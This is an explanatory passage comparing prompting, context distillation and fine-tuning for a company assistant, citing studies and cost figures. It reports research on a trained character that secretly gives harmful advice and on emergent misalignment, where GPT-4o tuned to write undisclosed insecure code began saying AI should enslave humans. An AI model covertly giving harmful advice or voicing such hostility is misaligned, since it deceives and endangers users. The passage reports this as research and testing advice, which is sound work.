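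*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared training and prompting with the same information, using Gemini 1.5 Flash. The facts were about fictional people or made-up words, so the model couldn't have learned them in pretraining. In one test, it learned from sentences that named a person and then described them, such as one introducing Daphne Barrington as the director of an invented film. It was then given a description and had to choose the right name from four options.

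The model was almost always right when all the sentences were in the prompt, but after ordinary fine-tuning on them it was almost always wrong, much worse than guessing. Training had taught it to end sentences with certain other names, and it chose those regardless of the description.

The prompt also did better when the model had to combine two statements, such as inferring that all troff are yomp from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon." Its advantage was smaller in a larger test with 110 linked categories of animals and objects, where other facts in the training data could support a reversed statement. Neither method did well when the model knew only which larger group a category belonged to and had to infer the rest.

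Fine-tuning largely caught up with prompting when Lampinen and colleagues added the implications of the training data to the data itself. They had a language model rephrase and reverse each sentence, then read the whole dataset and list what followed from combining its documents. Training on the original text plus these additions matched prompting on the reversed descriptions and did better in many of the other tests.

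They tested only one model, and only with multiple-choice questions. Still, the results suggest putting facts in the prompt when they fit, especially if customers will ask about them in unexpected ways. If the collection is too large for a prompt, the company could add the facts' consequences to it and then train on it. Long prompts can also confuse a model, which is why Lampinen and colleagues used only an eighth of the documents in their largest prompts.

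### Moving a prompt into the weights

Context distillation, which Askell and colleagues applied to their long prompt in 2021, trains a model to behave as if the prompt were still there. The original model, with weights θ, receives the prompt c and the request x. The new model, with weights θ′, receives only x. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their responses:

loss(θ′) = Σ p(y | c, x; θ) × log[ p(y | c, x; θ) / p(y | x; θ′) ]

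In practice, training compares the probabilities one token at a time.

Suppose the company's prompt leads the model to write "cold" before "water" with probability 0.9 and "hot" with probability 0.1. Without the prompt, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, and the loss at this token is 0.79. If training changes the unprompted probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.04. Distillation also teaches the model how likely "hot" should be, whereas supervised fine-tuning on a written response would only teach it that "cold" was right this time.

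Distilling a prompt into the model doesn't require anyone to write responses. But it can't teach the model more than the prompt already gets out of it, so if the prompted model still gives bad advice about silk, the distilled model will too.

### Training a character

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar approach to give an assistant a lasting character. The researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a humorous one, a loving one and one that secretly gives harmful advice. They then trained three tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

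A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of requests with the statements in its system prompt. The smaller model answered the same requests without them. DPO then trained the smaller model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. Next, the trained model wrote 10,000 texts about its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and supervised fine-tuning on these strengthened the character further.

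Maiya and colleagues tested whether the characters lasted by adding instructions for the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A separate classifier then tried to identify the character from each answer. Models that had only a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. The trained models kept their characters best on average. Activation steering also preserved the characters well on two of the models but poorly on the third.

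This test favours training in one respect. The character is now the trained model's default, so the model has no obvious reason to abandon it when trying to answer as its real self. A second test avoids this problem by having the original model write the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continue after the user says "Tell me more". The classifier scored 0.86 to 0.95 out of 1 at recognising the character when the models had been trained on their own texts, and 0.66 to 0.84 when they had not.

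An LLM judge also rated the trained models' answers more coherent than the prompted models' in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. But the judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had written the preferred training answers, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. All three models were small, and a larger one might follow a system prompt more reliably.

A friendly tone probably isn't worth this effort for the laundry company, because few customers will try to talk the assistant out of it. Training is easier to justify when a failure would do harm and some users will try to cause one.

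### What else training changes

Training a model on one task can make it worse at other tasks, or worse at learning them. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on maths with reinforcement learning and then tried to train it on HoVer-hard. Its score dropped to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. A model previously trained with the alternating method learned HoVer-hard almost as well as one with no earlier training, probably because the prompts had produced some of the earlier improvement, so the weights had changed less. At the same score, the model trained with the alternating method diverged up to 70% less from the original model.

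Character training had mixed effects on general ability. Training Llama on the loving character barely changed its score on MMLU, an exam-style knowledge test, from 67.4% to 65.3%. Training it on the harmful character reduced the score to 53.9%, perhaps because the training included subtly wrong answers. Training Qwen on a character devoted to human flourishing lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 54.7% to 47.9%.

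Narrow training can also change a model's conduct in areas that seem unrelated. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without disclosing the flaws. When asked a selected set of questions about other subjects, the tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data explained that they needed the insecure code for a class, so the model seems to have learned something about the intention behind the answers as well as the code. A company that tunes its assistant on a narrow task should therefore test it on ordinary conversations too.

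### What each option costs

A 2,000-token system prompt adds two billion input tokens over a million calls. Chen's cost figures for GPT-4.1 mini work out to $0.40 per million input tokens, so the prompt would cost $800. With a model ten times as expensive, it would cost $8,000. A prompt that had grown to 12,000 tokens, like the one in *SAGE*, would cost $4,800 at the lower price.

Caching reduces these costs. If many calls begin with exactly the same text, the provider can store the network's calculations for that text and charge less to reuse them. The discount varies, so the table below uses two illustrative values.

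The cost of training varies even more. Chen measured costs of $3 to $10 for single runs that trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write prompts. Gao and colleagues allowed up to three days on four H100 GPUs for each of their runs, or 288 GPU-hours, which would cost $864 at an assumed $3 an hour. If training makes the prompt unnecessary, it pays for itself after this many calls:

calls = cost of training / (tokens saved per call × price per token)

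| Price of the prompt's tokens | Prompt cost for a million calls | Calls to recover $10 | Calls to recover $864 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | $800 | 12,500 | 1.1 million |
| 75% discount | $200 | 50,000 | 4.3 million |
| 90% discount | $80 | 125,000 | 10.8 million |

These figures leave out people's time to collect good examples and test the result, which is often the largest expense. They also assume that the tuned model costs no more to run. If the company has to rent its own GPU, one A100 costs about $1,080 a month at the $1.50 an hour implied by Chen's figures, although this replaces the provider's charges for all tokens, not only the prompt's. With caching, saving tokens is seldom reason enough to train unless the company handles many millions of calls.

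Training may not be available. A company that rents a model can fine-tune it only if the provider sells that service, and Agrawal and colleagues note that developers often can't fine-tune the largest or best models. Developers can train open-weight models instead, but these may be weaker.

Prompts are also easier to move to a new model. GEPA's prompts optimized on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 mini itself. However, *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that optimized prompts often lose their advantage on another model or benchmark. Still, the company can test an old prompt on a new model in an afternoon. Tuned weights are of no use to a different model, so the company should keep its examples and tests to train again.
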